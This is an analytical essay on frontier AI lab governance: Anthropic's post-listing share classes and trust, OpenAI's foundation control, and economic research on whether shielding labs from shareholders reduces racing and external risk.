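# Does insulating a frontier AI lab from shareholders reduce racing and risk-taking?

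## Who controls the frontier AI labs, and the case for insulating them

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. As of December 2026, the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Training these models costs enormous sums, and most labs have raised at least part of the money from investors. Shareholders in an ordinary company have a claim on its profits and elect its directors, who can dismiss its managers. Several frontier labs limit this power. Trustees who own no part of Anthropic elect most of its board, a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Meta's founder holds most of the company's votes. Insulation refers to arrangements like these, which stop ordinary profit-seeking shareholders from choosing or removing the people who run a company.

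Supporters of insulation argue that managers who answer to profit-seeking shareholders will build powerful AI too quickly and put too little effort into making it safe. Sceptics doubt that changing who elects the directors would alter much when every lab is watching its rivals.

### Control without ownership

A share normally combines control rights (the power to choose directors and decide what the company does) with cash-flow rights (the right to a share of the profits). Ordinary shareholders are also the company's residual claimants, meaning they keep whatever is left after the company pays what it owes to employees, suppliers, lenders and tax authorities. Since every extra dollar of profit adds to what is left, shareholders have a reason to watch managers closely and press them for more profit.

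Lawyers can separate these rights. Suppose a small AI company has 1,000 ordinary shares, all held by investors, and one special share held by a trust. The trust elects four of the seven directors and the investors elect three. The special share pays no dividend, so if the company distributes $10 million in profit, the investors receive $10,000 a share and the trust receives nothing. The board must choose between releasing a new model at once and spending six months on further safety tests, at a cost of $3 million in lost sales. The investors' three directors vote to release, but the trust's four outvote them and the tests go ahead. The investors lose $3 million and cannot replace any of the four directors who voted for the tests.

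The trustees lost no money by that decision, as the design intended, but they would also have lost none by voting the other way. People with no stake in the profits have no financial reason to hurry or to be careful, so their caution has to come from the trust's charter, their own convictions, or whoever picked them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of these for-profit companies must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the document offering its shares to investors, states that benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term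 good. The status gives directors a defence if investors sue them for putting safety ahead of profit, but it does not change voting rights. Shareholders of a plain public benefit corporation still elect its directors, and under Delaware law only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

Real insulation therefore needs a second device. The most common is dual-class shares, in which some shares carry far more votes than others, usually to keep founders or a family in control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. A rarer device is the foundation-owned firm, a business controlled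 by a nonprofit foundation that must follow its charter. A foundation has no residual claimant, meaning that nobody may keep what it has left over, and its board must spend the money on the charter's purposes.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both a trust and a supervoting founder share. On November 18, 2026, it announced the sale of stock to the public at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and trading on the Nasdaq began the next day. The company now has five classes of stock.

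The public buys Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The large corporate partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before the underwriters' extra shares. Amazon and Google, two of the biggest outside owners, therefore have no say in who sits on the board.

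Class F is a single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It pays nothing but carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. However many Class A shares Anthropic issues, their holders divide the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. By Lichtenberg's figures, each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it and can outvote everyone else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would not reduce the Class F share's votes. The founders lose this control only if most of them cannot agree. They must then vote the share in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes,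 so ordinary shareholders decide.

Class T, also a single share, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets the trustees elect the other four directors. The trust has no claim on profits. It has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued the prospectus. According to Zinner, trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. The four in office in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

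Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no claim on profits, and employees can vote it only on a few matters. It is important because it gives employees a check on the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the October filing, one of the trust's four seats is a "designated" seat. When the trustees name someone to that seat, or try to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse. The employees then decide by vote.

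The trustees can count on three seats and the founders on three, so the designated seat decides which side has a majority. For that seat, the trustees need either the committee's consent or the staff's support. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. Anthropic could put her there because Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company", exempt from the usual rule that such committees be independent of management, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists among its ten main findings that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' power is narrower than "overrule" suggests, because they cannot put their own candidate in the designated seat. If the staff agree, the founders can block the trustees' choice or keep an occupant whom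 the trustees want to remove.

A vacant seat can also deprive the trust of its board majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the charter in force before the listing and noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, so for some months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. Under that charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the listed company has kept the tie-break, blocking a nominee to an empty trust seat would be enough to let the chief executive decide votes on which the board split evenly.

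The founders may give up the founder share ten years after the listing, and it lapses automatically once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a classic defence against takeovers. The trust would continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders voted to end it, or until it withdrew with the board's approval. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped set up the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the supermajority of stockholders needed to override the trust would grow over time, because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful.

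These arrangements determine who sits on the board, but not who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a question. The pre-listing charter did require Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

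### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the equity. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

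On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trustees, since it controls every board seat rather than four of seven and has an explicit power over releases. But it also has a large stake in the profits, so a delay that cut the business's value by $1 billion would cost it about $260 million. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought the settlement better than earlier proposals that would have reduced the nonprofit to handing out grants, but said of this overlap that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some allowance for the problem. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. The chief executive, Sam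 Altman, or a designated alternate still routinely decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release.

The other labs have no trust or foundation above them. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the shareholder votes through supervoting shares. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with a small minority of the equity, so investors who dislike his spending on AI can sell their shares but cannot outvote him. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). DeepSeek, in China, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and its founder Liang Wenfeng has run it without public shareholders.

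| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Who has the claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees elect four of seven, one subject to a check by the board and staff; the founders' share decides the other three | Class A and Class N shareholders, including founders, Amazon and Google; the trust has none |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | The Foundation (26%); investors and staff hold the rest |
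| Google DeepMind | Alphabet runs it; Page and Brin have about half of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | Meta's shareholders |
| xAI | SpaceX, under Musk | SpaceX's shareholders |
| DeepSeek | Liang, the founder | Liang and his fellow owners |

By the plain definition, then, nearly every leading lab has some insulation from ordinary shareholders. What differs is who got the power instead.

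### The case for insulation

Anthropic has made the fullest argument for giving that power to outsiders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose at "key junctures", when it expects the consequences of a decision to reach far beyond the company. The argument is that the gains from releasing a model early go largely to the lab's owners, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who own nothing in it. Directors who can lose their seats for giving up profit will therefore tend to give too little weight to the harm. Anthropic's remedy is to have trustees choose directors, and to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic" so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. Anthropic (2026)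 reaffirmed this when it announced Bernanke's appointment, saying that trustees hold no equity and are independent of both management and investors.

A lab that stayed a charity would have no shareholders, but it could hardly pay for its computers. Selling cash-flow rights while keeping control rights is meant to solve that problem. The lawyers behind the trust called it a "modest experiment" through which Anthropic hoped to achieve both profit and the public good.

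The argument for giving founders a share of control is different. Anthropic told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is a claim about their commitment, not their financial disinterest. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, though their pledge to give most of it away weakens the financial incentive. OpenAI's Foundation differs from both trustees and founders, as a charity with a large financial stake in the business it supervises. The argument for disinterested trustees therefore doesn't necessarily support control by founders, and evidence about one kind of controller may not apply to another.

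Even with trustees, much depends on who they are. Frazier called the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped choose the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The backgrounds of its four members in October partly support his view, though one is a former central banker who knows something about how an institution's failure can bring down others.

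Supporters also promise less than "slowing the race" suggests. Anthropic says its aim is balance. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly account of progress towards its charter, has five headings: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal and legally backed practice, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. The pace of development is not among them. The people who claim that insulation makes a lab slower as well as safer are mostly outside observers, and their claim needs more support than Anthropic's own.

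### What the argument needs

Spelled out in full, the case for insulating a frontier lab from its shareholders rests on six premises.

1. Shareholders push a lab towards speed and danger. If investors feared accidents as much as the public does, or took little interest in how fast a lab moved, taking away their votes would remove nothing that mattered.

2. The controllers who replace them are more cautious. Somebody always chooses the directors. Trustees, founders and foundations may care more about safety than a pension fund does, or they may simply have other ambitions, such as being first.

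3. They stay cautious when rivals advance. Racing means speeding up capability work, or cutting safety work, because a rival is close or ahead, and a person with no shares can still feel that pressure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

4. When one lab slows, rivals do not fill the gap. The part of a slowdown that rivals cancel by doing more is the offset. If a lab holds back a dangerous capability for six months and a competitor releases the same thing after one, the public has gained one month.

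5. Insulation holds when tested. A legal right to dismiss a chief executive is worth only as much as the board's ability to make the dismissal stick, and in November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman and had him back within days.

6. No other source of pressure takes the shareholders' place. Labs also depend on lenders, chip suppliers, cloud providers, customers and staff. Some of Anthropic's suppliers own its non-voting shares and also have contractual rights over its financing and rent, although Zinner notes that the existence of those rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

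Two conclusions depend on different sets of these premises. An insulated lab can behave more safely than it otherwise would even if rivals fill every gap it leaves by holding back models, because their releases do not undo its extra testing of the models it does release. For insulation to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities in the world, rivals must also fill much less than the whole gap.

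Each premise may hold only in part, and the shortfalls compound. In an invented example, shareholder pressure cuts four months of safety testing from each major model. New controllers would restore three of those months if the lab had no competitors, but only a month and a half with a rival close behind. Rivals then cancel two-thirds of that delay, so the world gets the dangerous capability about two weeks later. Even those two weeks depend on the controllers keeping their power and on no lender or supplier starting to make the demands that shareholders used to make.

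## Three kinds of risk, and which owners fear which

Whether shareholders push a lab towards danger, as the first premise claims, depends on the type of risk. Financial risk is the chance that the company loses money or fails, for instance because it has borrowed heavily to build data centres. Technical risk is the chance that costly research leads nowhere, as when a lab spends a billion dollars training a model that is no better than its last one. External risk is the chance of harm to people outside the company, most of which the company will not pay for. If criminals use a lab's model to shut down a city's power grid, most of the harm falls on the residents.

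A lab can lower one of these risks while raising another. If it drops a speculative research project to rush out a half-tested product, it reduces its technical risk, probably improves its finances, and exposes everyone else to more harm.

### What business researchers measure

In business research, "risk-taking" nearly always concerns the company's own money: how much its profits swing, how much it borrows, and how much it spends on research that may fail. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011), in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, traced the ultimate owners of large European companies, listed and private, to see whether an owner with stakes in many firms runs a company differently from an owner with most of their wealth in one. They measured risk mainly by the volatility of a company's operating profit as a share of its assets, after subtracting the average for its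 industry and country.

Diversified owners took more risk. Volatility was 7.5% higher at the third quartile of diversification than at the first. The largest shareholder controlled 64% of the votes on average, so these owners could set the level of risk. Successions gave some evidence that diversification was the cause. Heirs tended to hold less diversified portfolios than the people they replaced, and risk-taking fell after they took over. The explanation is that an owner with a hundred investments can better afford to lose one than an owner who has only one.

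This doesn't show that a founder with a whole fortune in one lab would be more careful about harming outsiders than a diversified investor. A chemical plant that poisons a river for twenty years without a fine has steady profits, so it would score as low-risk. Low borrowing, which is common among foundation-owned firms, reduces the chance of bankruptcy but isn't evidence that a firm avoids harming outsiders.

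Worries about frontier AI mainly concern external risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. The company added that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

### Limited liability

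When a company cannot pay its debts, its creditors can take the company's assets but not its shareholders' houses or savings. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000. This rule, limited liability, lets strangers invest in a business without having to watch everything it does. It also caps shareholders' losses but not their gains.

The company's own liability has a limit too, because a court cannot collect money that the company does not have. Lawyers call a defendant in this position "judgment proof". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the idea to AI labs and cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. By those figures, a lab with $1 trillion could pay for the damage from eight hurricanes like Katrina, but only a sixteenth of the cost of the pandemic.

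Fear of lawsuits may therefore make owners careful about medium-sized accidents but have little effect on how they treat the worst ones. If an accident bankrupts the lab, its shareholders lose the same amount whether the harm is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. They still have a reason to prevent such an accident, but a much weaker one than the victims have.

Friedman proposes that all frontier companies jointly cover any damages that one of them cannot pay, with riskier companies owing more. Each lab's owners would then lose money from a rival's accident, which would give them a reason to want the rival to be careful.

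### One release, judged by different owners

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion is sure to gain $50 billion if it releases a model early, but the release carries a 2% chance of an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. That loss would include the lab's entire value, $5 trillion of other listed shares, and $4 trillion in damage to homes, small businesses, public services, and people's lives and health.

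The lab's owners can expect to lose 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion, so the release leaves them $30 billion ahead on average. The world can expect to lose 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, which leaves it $150 billion worse off.

An investor who holds 1% of the lab and 1% of all other listed shares expects to make $0.3 billion on the lab and lose $1 billion on the rest, and so opposes the release. An investor with 1% of the lab would oppose the release if they owned more than 0.3% of the rest of the market.

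| Who judges the release | Losses they count | Expected result | Highest accident risk they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who own only the lab | $1 trillion | +$30 billion | 5% |
| People who own the whole stock market | $6 trillion | −$70 billion | 0.83% |
| A government whose country would suffer a quarter of the harm | $2.5 trillion | 0 | 2% |
| The world | $10 trillion | −$150 billion | 0.5% |

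The last column is the $50 billion gain divided by the losses each party counts. If the accident risk were 0.7%, even investors who owned the whole market would approve a release that leaves the world worse off, because they don't count the $4 trillion in losses outside the stock market.

A founder's choice is harder to predict. Suppose the founder has $20 billion in the lab and $1 billion elsewhere. The release adds 5% to the lab's value, which gives the founder a $1 billion gain and a 2% chance of losing $20 billion. The average outcome is a gain, but a founder who mainly wants to stay rich might well refuse the bet. Faccio and colleagues found this caution in undiversified owners. Such caution protects the public only when the accident would also destroy the lab. If the lab would survive, perhaps because nobody could prove that its model caused the harm, the same founder has no financial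 reason to wait.

Founders also want things other than money. Friedman quotes Elon Musk explaining that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". A founder who believes this will think an accident is likely anyway and see little to gain by holding back. A founder who thinks rivals are less careful can also decide to go ahead out of concern for safety.

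A foundation with most of its wealth in the lab is in the founder's financial position, except that nobody may take its money for personal use. Trustees who see their job as funding good causes will want the endowment to grow, or at least survive, so they will judge the release much as any large shareholder would. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would bring it an expected $7.8 billion from this release. Trustees who think their charter is about humanity's welfare should count the full $10 trillion and refuse. The foundation could therefore approve or refuse the release, depending on how its board interprets a few sentences in the charter.

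A government counts harm to citizens who own no shares, but it has less reason to count harm abroad. In the table, a country that would suffer a quarter of the damage and keep the whole gain breaks even. If its government also believed that the model would bring a military advantage over a rival state, it would approve. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) include government entry in a mathematical model of companies racing to build AI as capable as people. They find that government entry can improve welfare in some circumstances, but the government they describe is cautious. In the same model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value.

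### Why diversified shareholders might want less racing

By this arithmetic, the most diversified shareholders are the most likely to oppose a dangerous release. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues more generally that investors who own a slice of the whole market should rationally want to limit the damage that one of their companies does to the others. She uses this to explain why large investors pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions.

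Shared ownership could also weaken the motive to race. Suppose $40 billion of the lab's $50 billion gain comes from customers who leave a rival lab. A founder who owns shares only in the first lab counts the full $50 billion, but an investor with equal stakes in both counts only $10 billion because the rival loses the other $40 billion. With a gain of only $10 billion, a holder of the whole market would reject the release at any accident risk above about 0.17%.

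Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. It has become much more common as index funds, which buy every company on a list, have grown. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reports how much weight a large American company would put on another's profits if companies acted purely in their shareholders' interests. At zero a company ignores the other's profits, and at one it treats them as its own. This weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017.

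The best-known test of whether companies behave this way is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014). It compared American air routes over time and found that ticket prices rose where the airlines serving a route came to share more of their owners. Because ticket prices could affect who owns the airlines, the paper also used a merger between two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, that had nothing to do with airfares. Prices rose more on the routes where that merger increased shared ownership.

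Evidence on innovation is more relevant to the pace of AI research than evidence on airfares. *Innovation* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2024) describes two opposing effects of common ownership. An invention takes customers from rivals, which a common owner dislikes, but it also gives other companies ideas they can use, which a common owner likes because the benefit stays within the portfolio. Across listed American companies, more common ownership was associated with less innovation where firms sold similar products, and with more where they worked on similar technology. The two effects roughly cancelled, with about half the companies on each side.

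Frontier labs are probably close to one another in both products and technology. They sell similar products to the same customers, learn from one another's papers and hire one another's staff. They resemble IBM and Apple, which the study rates as close in both, more than IBM and Intel, which shared technology but hardly competed. So the theory does not settle whether common owners would want AI labs to slow down or speed up. The causal evidence is also thin. When Antón and colleagues used the BlackRock merger as a test, they found some effect on patents but none on research spending, and no robust evidence that shared owners hold back innovation between product rivals.

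*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) provides the closest evidence of owners calling off a race. Venture capital firms with stakes in several drug startups held back projects and withheld funding at the lagging ones. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which suggests that the firms wanted to avoid paying twice for the same discovery. An owner of several AI labs might do the same, since training runs are expensive. But these investors cut funding to the laggards, not the leader. In AI, that would leave fewer competitors and might ease the pressure on the leading lab, but it would not directly delay that lab's next model.

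### Objections

Researchers still dispute the airline result. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, split the measure of common ownership into the airlines' market shares and their owners. The measure still predicted prices when they kept the real market shares and made up the owners, but not when they kept the real owners and substituted other market shares. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, replied that the second test was faulty. They said that when an airline left a route, the test set its share to zero without adjusting the others, so the supposedly fixed shares still changed with the number of competitors. After correcting this, they found a stronger link between ownership and prices than in their original work.

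The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Common Ownership Study Overview* (2025) reported no significant positive link between common ownership and prices in any of 52 industries. The committee draws members from finance and takes money from corporations. On the other side of the debate, Tecu co-wrote both the airline study and the survey that defends it.

Even if common ownership affects competition, broad investors may want AI sooner. Azar and Vives (2021), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that airfares rose when shareholders owned several airlines but fell when they owned companies across many industries. A plausible reason is that broad investors also own businesses that buy plane tickets. They own businesses that buy AI as well. An owner of the whole market would support the early release in the example if it also added more than $70 billion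 to the value of the lab's customers, but the world would still lose on average unless it added more than $150 billion.

Such investors also rarely act. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, answers that they can weaken competition without acting, because owners who leave managers alone are failing to push them to compete. That argument holds if managers left to themselves prefer a quiet life. The founders of AI labs show little sign of that, so passive shareholders may leave them free to race.

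Fund managers also have weak incentives to intervene, since most of the money they manage belongs to clients. A manager charging 0.1% a year would lose $0.7 million in annual fees on the investor's $0.7 billion expected loss in the example, hardly enough to justify a public fight with a $1 trillion company. BlackRock supported over 40% of shareholder resolutions on environmental and social matters in 2021 and under 2% in 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026).

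Antitrust law has become an obstacle too. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, for allegedly using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reported that a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, denying wrongdoing, and promised not to oppose directors in order to change a company's environmental or social conduct. Ederer and Tecu note that federal antitrust officials told the court that protections for passive investors do not cover using shares in competitors to encourage market-wide cuts in output. An index fund that asked every AI lab to delay its next model would risk a similar lawsuit.

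Diversified shareholders at Meta and Anthropic could not force a delay even if they wanted one, because the founders can outvote them. Google comes close to being a common owner, since it runs DeepMind and holds a large stake in Anthropic, but its Anthropic shares carry no general vote. So insulation has taken power from the shareholders with the widest financial reasons for caution, as well as from those who just want a quick profit.

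It is also doubtful that many investors take catastrophe into account when they buy. According to Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking*, an opinion article, almost nobody asks the managers of private funds whether they checked a lab's safety practices before investing. One difficulty is that there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. Human extinction is even harder to price, because nobody would be left to collect on any investment. The diversified investor in the example opposes the release because the accident risk is known to be 2%. An investor with the same portfolio who put the risk at 0.5% would expect to make money and would vote in favour.

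## What shareholder pressure does to research and risk

We can calculate from a shareholder's portfolio how they should vote on a risky release, but shareholders seldom get to vote on such decisions. Most of their influence comes through the share price. If it falls far enough, someone may attempt a hostile takeover, buying the company against its managers' wishes and usually replacing them. Economists have disagreed since the takeover wave of the 1980s about how this threat changes managers' behaviour. Some think it makes them neglect long-term work, while others think it keeps them from shirking.

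### Short-termism

Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, starts from the fact that managers know more about their company than its shareholders do. A company that spends heavily on a project with a distant payoff reports low profits in the meantime. Shareholders who can't tell why profits are low may value the company at less than it is worth, which lets a buyer acquire it cheaply. Managers who want to keep control therefore favour this year's profit over long-term projects.

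*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that managers would sacrifice future profit to raise current profit even if intelligent investors saw through it. In Stein's model, a manager can secretly raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by skimping on customer service. Suppose investors treat half of any unexpected rise in profit as permanent and want a 10% return. An extra $1 of profit now leads them to expect an extra 50 cents every year, which adds $5 to the value of the shares. A manager who will sell a tenth of her shares this year gets the $1 as a dividend and another 50 cents from the higher share price, but she bears next year's cost only on the nine-tenths she keeps. She will therefore sacrifice up to $1.83 next year to report $1 more now, so she will refuse any hidden investment that returns less than 83%. If she planned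 to sell nothing, she would sacrifice at most $1.10.

Investors in the model expect every manager to inflate profits, so they discount all reported profits accordingly. Every manager keeps inflating them because one who stopped would look worse than she was.

Managers under shareholder pressure cut what outsiders can't see. Stein thought spending on plant and equipment was the least likely to suffer, because it shows up clearly in the accounts. An AI lab's data centres are easy to see, but hardly anyone outside the lab would know if a team had three weeks for safety testing instead of ten.

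Stein pointed out that a company that must sell new shares to raise cash has the same reason to worry about its share price as one facing a takeover threat. Anthropic's founders can block any hostile bid, but the company still needs money. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

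Stein expected start-ups to feel less of this pressure, since their current profits reveal little about their future ones. The same is true of frontier labs, but their investors may watch other measures, such as revenue growth or how the latest model ranks against its rivals, and a lab can rush to improve those too.

### The quiet life

On the opposing view, managers complain about impatient shareholders because they want to be left alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) concluded in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* that when shareholders lose some of their hold over managers, managers avoid effort and unpleasantness, such as closing an old factory or arguing with staff over pay.

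Gormley and Matsa's *Playing it Safe?* (2014) describes how managers, like undiversified owners, have a lot to lose if their company fails, because their salary and reputation depend on it. They may therefore work hard to avoid gambles that shareholders would like them to take.

The two theories predict opposite effects on an AI lab. If the short-termism theory is right and shareholders are too impatient, an insulated lab will do more long-term research, including ambitious work on new capabilities, and will have less reason to skimp on hidden work such as safety testing. If the quiet-life theory is right and shareholders are what keeps managers working, an insulated lab will do less research of every kind, including safety research. Neither theory predicts that insulation will make a lab both slower and safer, which would require managers to be lazy about capabilities but diligent about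 safety.

### Private and listed companies

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) compared the accounts of 99,040 private American companies with those of listed companies of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011. They assumed that private owners, who are few and often run the business themselves, put less short-term pressure on managers. The private companies invested substantially more than the listed ones, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities.

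Lazy managers at the listed companies could have produced the same pattern. To check, Asker and colleagues looked at how strongly share prices reacted to news about profits. Where prices didn't react, listed and private companies responded to opportunities equally well. The more prices reacted, the less well listed companies responded, while private companies' responses stayed the same, which is hard to explain by laziness. Companies that listed without raising new money also invested more in the five years before listing than afterwards.

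The median private company in the data had $1.2 million in assets and the median listed company had $392 million, so the study matched large private companies with small listed ones. The biggest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities much better than the rest, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion at its offer price.

By contrast, *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) found in American tax returns that research and development made up a larger share of investment at listed companies than at private ones, by 11 percentage points after allowing for size, age and structure. Companies raised that share by an average of 17 points after listing, and those that left the stock market cut it sharply. The researchers accept that listing may not be the cause, since a company planning more research may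 go public to pay for it.

Shareholders may affect frontier labs more by funding research than by pressuring managers. Few private owners could finance a series of training runs alone, so selling shares speeds a lab up whether or not the buyers ever pressure its managers. The usual way to insulate a lab is to sell cash-flow rights but keep control rights, which leaves this effect in place.

Neither comparison captures how original the research is. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) addresses this by studying companies that filed to go public and then either listed or withdrew. Their decisions depended partly on how the Nasdaq moved in the two months after they filed. Those movements were luck, so Bernstein could use them to separate the effect of listing from differences in the kind of company that lists. The data covered nearly 40,000 patents and companies that filed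 between 1985 and 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

Going public left companies' number of patents unchanged but cut later citations to them, a common measure of originality, by 40%. Important inventors left, and those who stayed produced less-cited work. Within five years, almost a third of the companies' patents had been acquired through takeovers. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), which summarises a study in the Journal of Marketing Research, similarly reports that newly listed companies launched more innovations but less groundbreaking ones.

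Bernstein found some evidence that managers of listed companies fear for their careers. He also considered a more benign explanation, that companies with money from the stock market can turn to selling what they have already invented. If either explanation held for a listed AI lab, the lab would move researchers from risky new ideas to products, which might delay its next breakthrough but speed up its next release.

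### Laws against takeovers

In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The most studied kind, the business combination law, generally stops a buyer from merging a company into its own business for several years unless the company's board agreed in advance. Protection depends on the state where a company is incorporated, which is often not where it operates. Economists can therefore compare neighbouring companies in the same industry, only some of which gained protection, and this comparison is the closest thing they have to an experiment on insulating companies from shareholders.

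Bertrand and Mullainathan found that companies protected by antitakeover laws paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while their productivity and profitability fell. Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, found that protected companies also produced fewer patents, with fewer citations each, and that most of the drop came two or more years after the laws passed. Both findings suggest that insulating a lab from shareholders would slow it down.

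The managers in Gormley and Matsa's study were busier. After the laws passed, protected companies made 27% more acquisitions than comparable companies, often of steady, cash-rich businesses in other industries, and the buyers' share prices fell in response. The additional deals came from companies close to financial trouble and from managers who owned a larger than usual part of the company. Protected companies' share volatility also fell by about 5%, and their cash holdings rose by 13%. An AI founder with a fortune in one lab might likewise keep more cash, borrow less and buy a steady software business. That might slow the lab a little by leaving less money for computers, but it would lower the lab's financial risk without lowering external risk.

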